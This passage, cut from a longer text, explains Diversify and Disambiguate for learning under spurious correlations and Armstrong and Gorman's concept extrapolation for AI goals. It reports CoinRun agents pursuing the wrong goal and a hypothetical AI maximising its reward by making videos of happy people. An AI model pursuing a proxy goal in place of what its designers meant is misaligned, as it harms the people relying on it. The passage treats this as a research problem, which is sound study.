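KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are the same. MI is therefore zero when one head's label gives no information about the other's. The last term of the loss keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix p(y), such as the one in the training set. Without it, a head could differ from the others by giving every unlabelled input the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these terms.

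Suppose there is one unlabelled input in each quarter of the plane, and one head labels them by whether they are left or right of the vertical axis. Its mutual information with an identical head is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The value is the same for a head that always gives the opposite label, because each head's label still determines the other's. It is zero for a head that labels the inputs by whether they are above or below the horizontal axis. The loss therefore favours heads that rely on different features over heads that always contradict each other.

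To choose a head, the learner ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks for the labels of the top few, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. On an input where two heads give different labels, exactly one is right. If one head is right on 90% of these inputs, the learner will choose it 90% of the time using one label, and 97% of the time using the majority result from three inputs picked at random. Labels for inputs on which the heads agree don't help the learner choose, and neither do many labels from well inside the data. Examples just beyond the edge of the data can be more informative.

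Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, in a version where every water bird in the training set appeared against water and every land bird against land. The unlabelled photographs also included the other combinations. The table shows accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background, with two heads or two networks.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
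| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Best member of an ordinary ensemble, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4% |

Using labels to choose between members hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, because both members relied on the background. Diversify and Disambiguate did better with four extra labels than two methods that use the labels for further training did with 128. It also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images.

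Diversify and Disambiguate did less well on a collection of photographs of faces. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55%, while another method reached 81% with settings tuned on that group. When both methods were tuned on average accuracy instead, Diversify and Disambiguate stayed at 55% and the other method fell to 41%.

The method can choose only among the rules it has kept. Learning that q is an A excludes the line y = x but not the line y = 5x, which also fits all nine examples and labels q as A. The lines x = 0 and y = 5x give (5, 30) different labels, so a learner that had kept both would need another label there.

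A learner can avoid mistakes if it has a finite list of rules that is sure to include the right one. It answers only when every rule that fits the labels so far gives the same answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and asks for the label. Each correct label it receives this way excludes at least one rule, so a list of 100 rules leads to at most 99 questions. This is a simple case of the Knows What It Knows framework, from 2008. *Open-Category Classification* notes that researchers know of no efficient version for classes of rules as complex as neural networks.

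### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, apply the same two stages to the goals of AI systems. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes how the features someone used to define a goal can stop occurring together in a new situation, which he calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the goal sensibly to that situation.

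A common example is the computer game CoinRun, in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit every reward equally well. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. Armstrong and Gorman want a system to generate both goals, then either find out which one its designers meant or act in a way that satisfies both, for example by collecting the coin on its way to the right-hand end.

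One way to satisfy both is to maximise a conservative mix of the two rewards:

R = log R₁ + log R₂

Suppose an AI system learns from videos of happy people. R₁ could be the number of people it makes happy, and R₂ the number of videos of happy people it makes. It has ten hours, and in each hour it can make one person happy or produce ten videos. If it maximises R₁ + R₂, it spends all ten hours on videos. If it maximises R = log R₁ + log R₂ instead, it spends five hours on each, because R falls without limit as either reward approaches zero. Counting videos in tens or thousands only adds a constant to R, so it doesn't change the plan.

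This caution wastes half the time if only R₁ matters, and it would waste nine tenths if only one of ten equally demanding candidate goals mattered. A mix also requires actions that can serve several goals at once. No label for q is partly A and partly B, so a classifier in the same position has to abstain or ask for a label.

The system also needs a way to determine which goals to consider. Armstrong gives the example of pictures of one handwritten digit above another, where both digits are 0 or both are 1 in the labelled pictures. People see two possible rules, based on the upper or lower digit, but any curve or stroke could be the basis for another. Unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1 distinguish the upper-digit rule from the lower-digit rule, while pictures that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another distinguish rules based on other features. In Diversify and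 Disambiguate, the unlabelled inputs also determine which differences between heads count.

Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that toy examples of extrapolation failing are easy to construct, mainly cases where there are too many options and the consequences of a bad choice are too severe. He thinks it is largely an experimental question whether human values can be extended safely to very unfamiliar situations.

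Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is cautiously optimistic that systems can generate several candidate goals and detect when they conflict, but he is less sure what should happen next. An image classifier can show a person the pictures on which its candidates disagree, and a forager can take the mushroom at q to an expert. A much more capable system, however, may have concepts so complicated that no one understands them. When two of these concepts conflict, Byrnes doesn't know how anyone would write code that asks a person to choose between them in terms that person can follow.

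One possible solution is to give the system the goal of learning what the person wants and let it work out for itself how to ask. But its questions would then depend on that goal being right, so they couldn't guard against a mistake in the goal.
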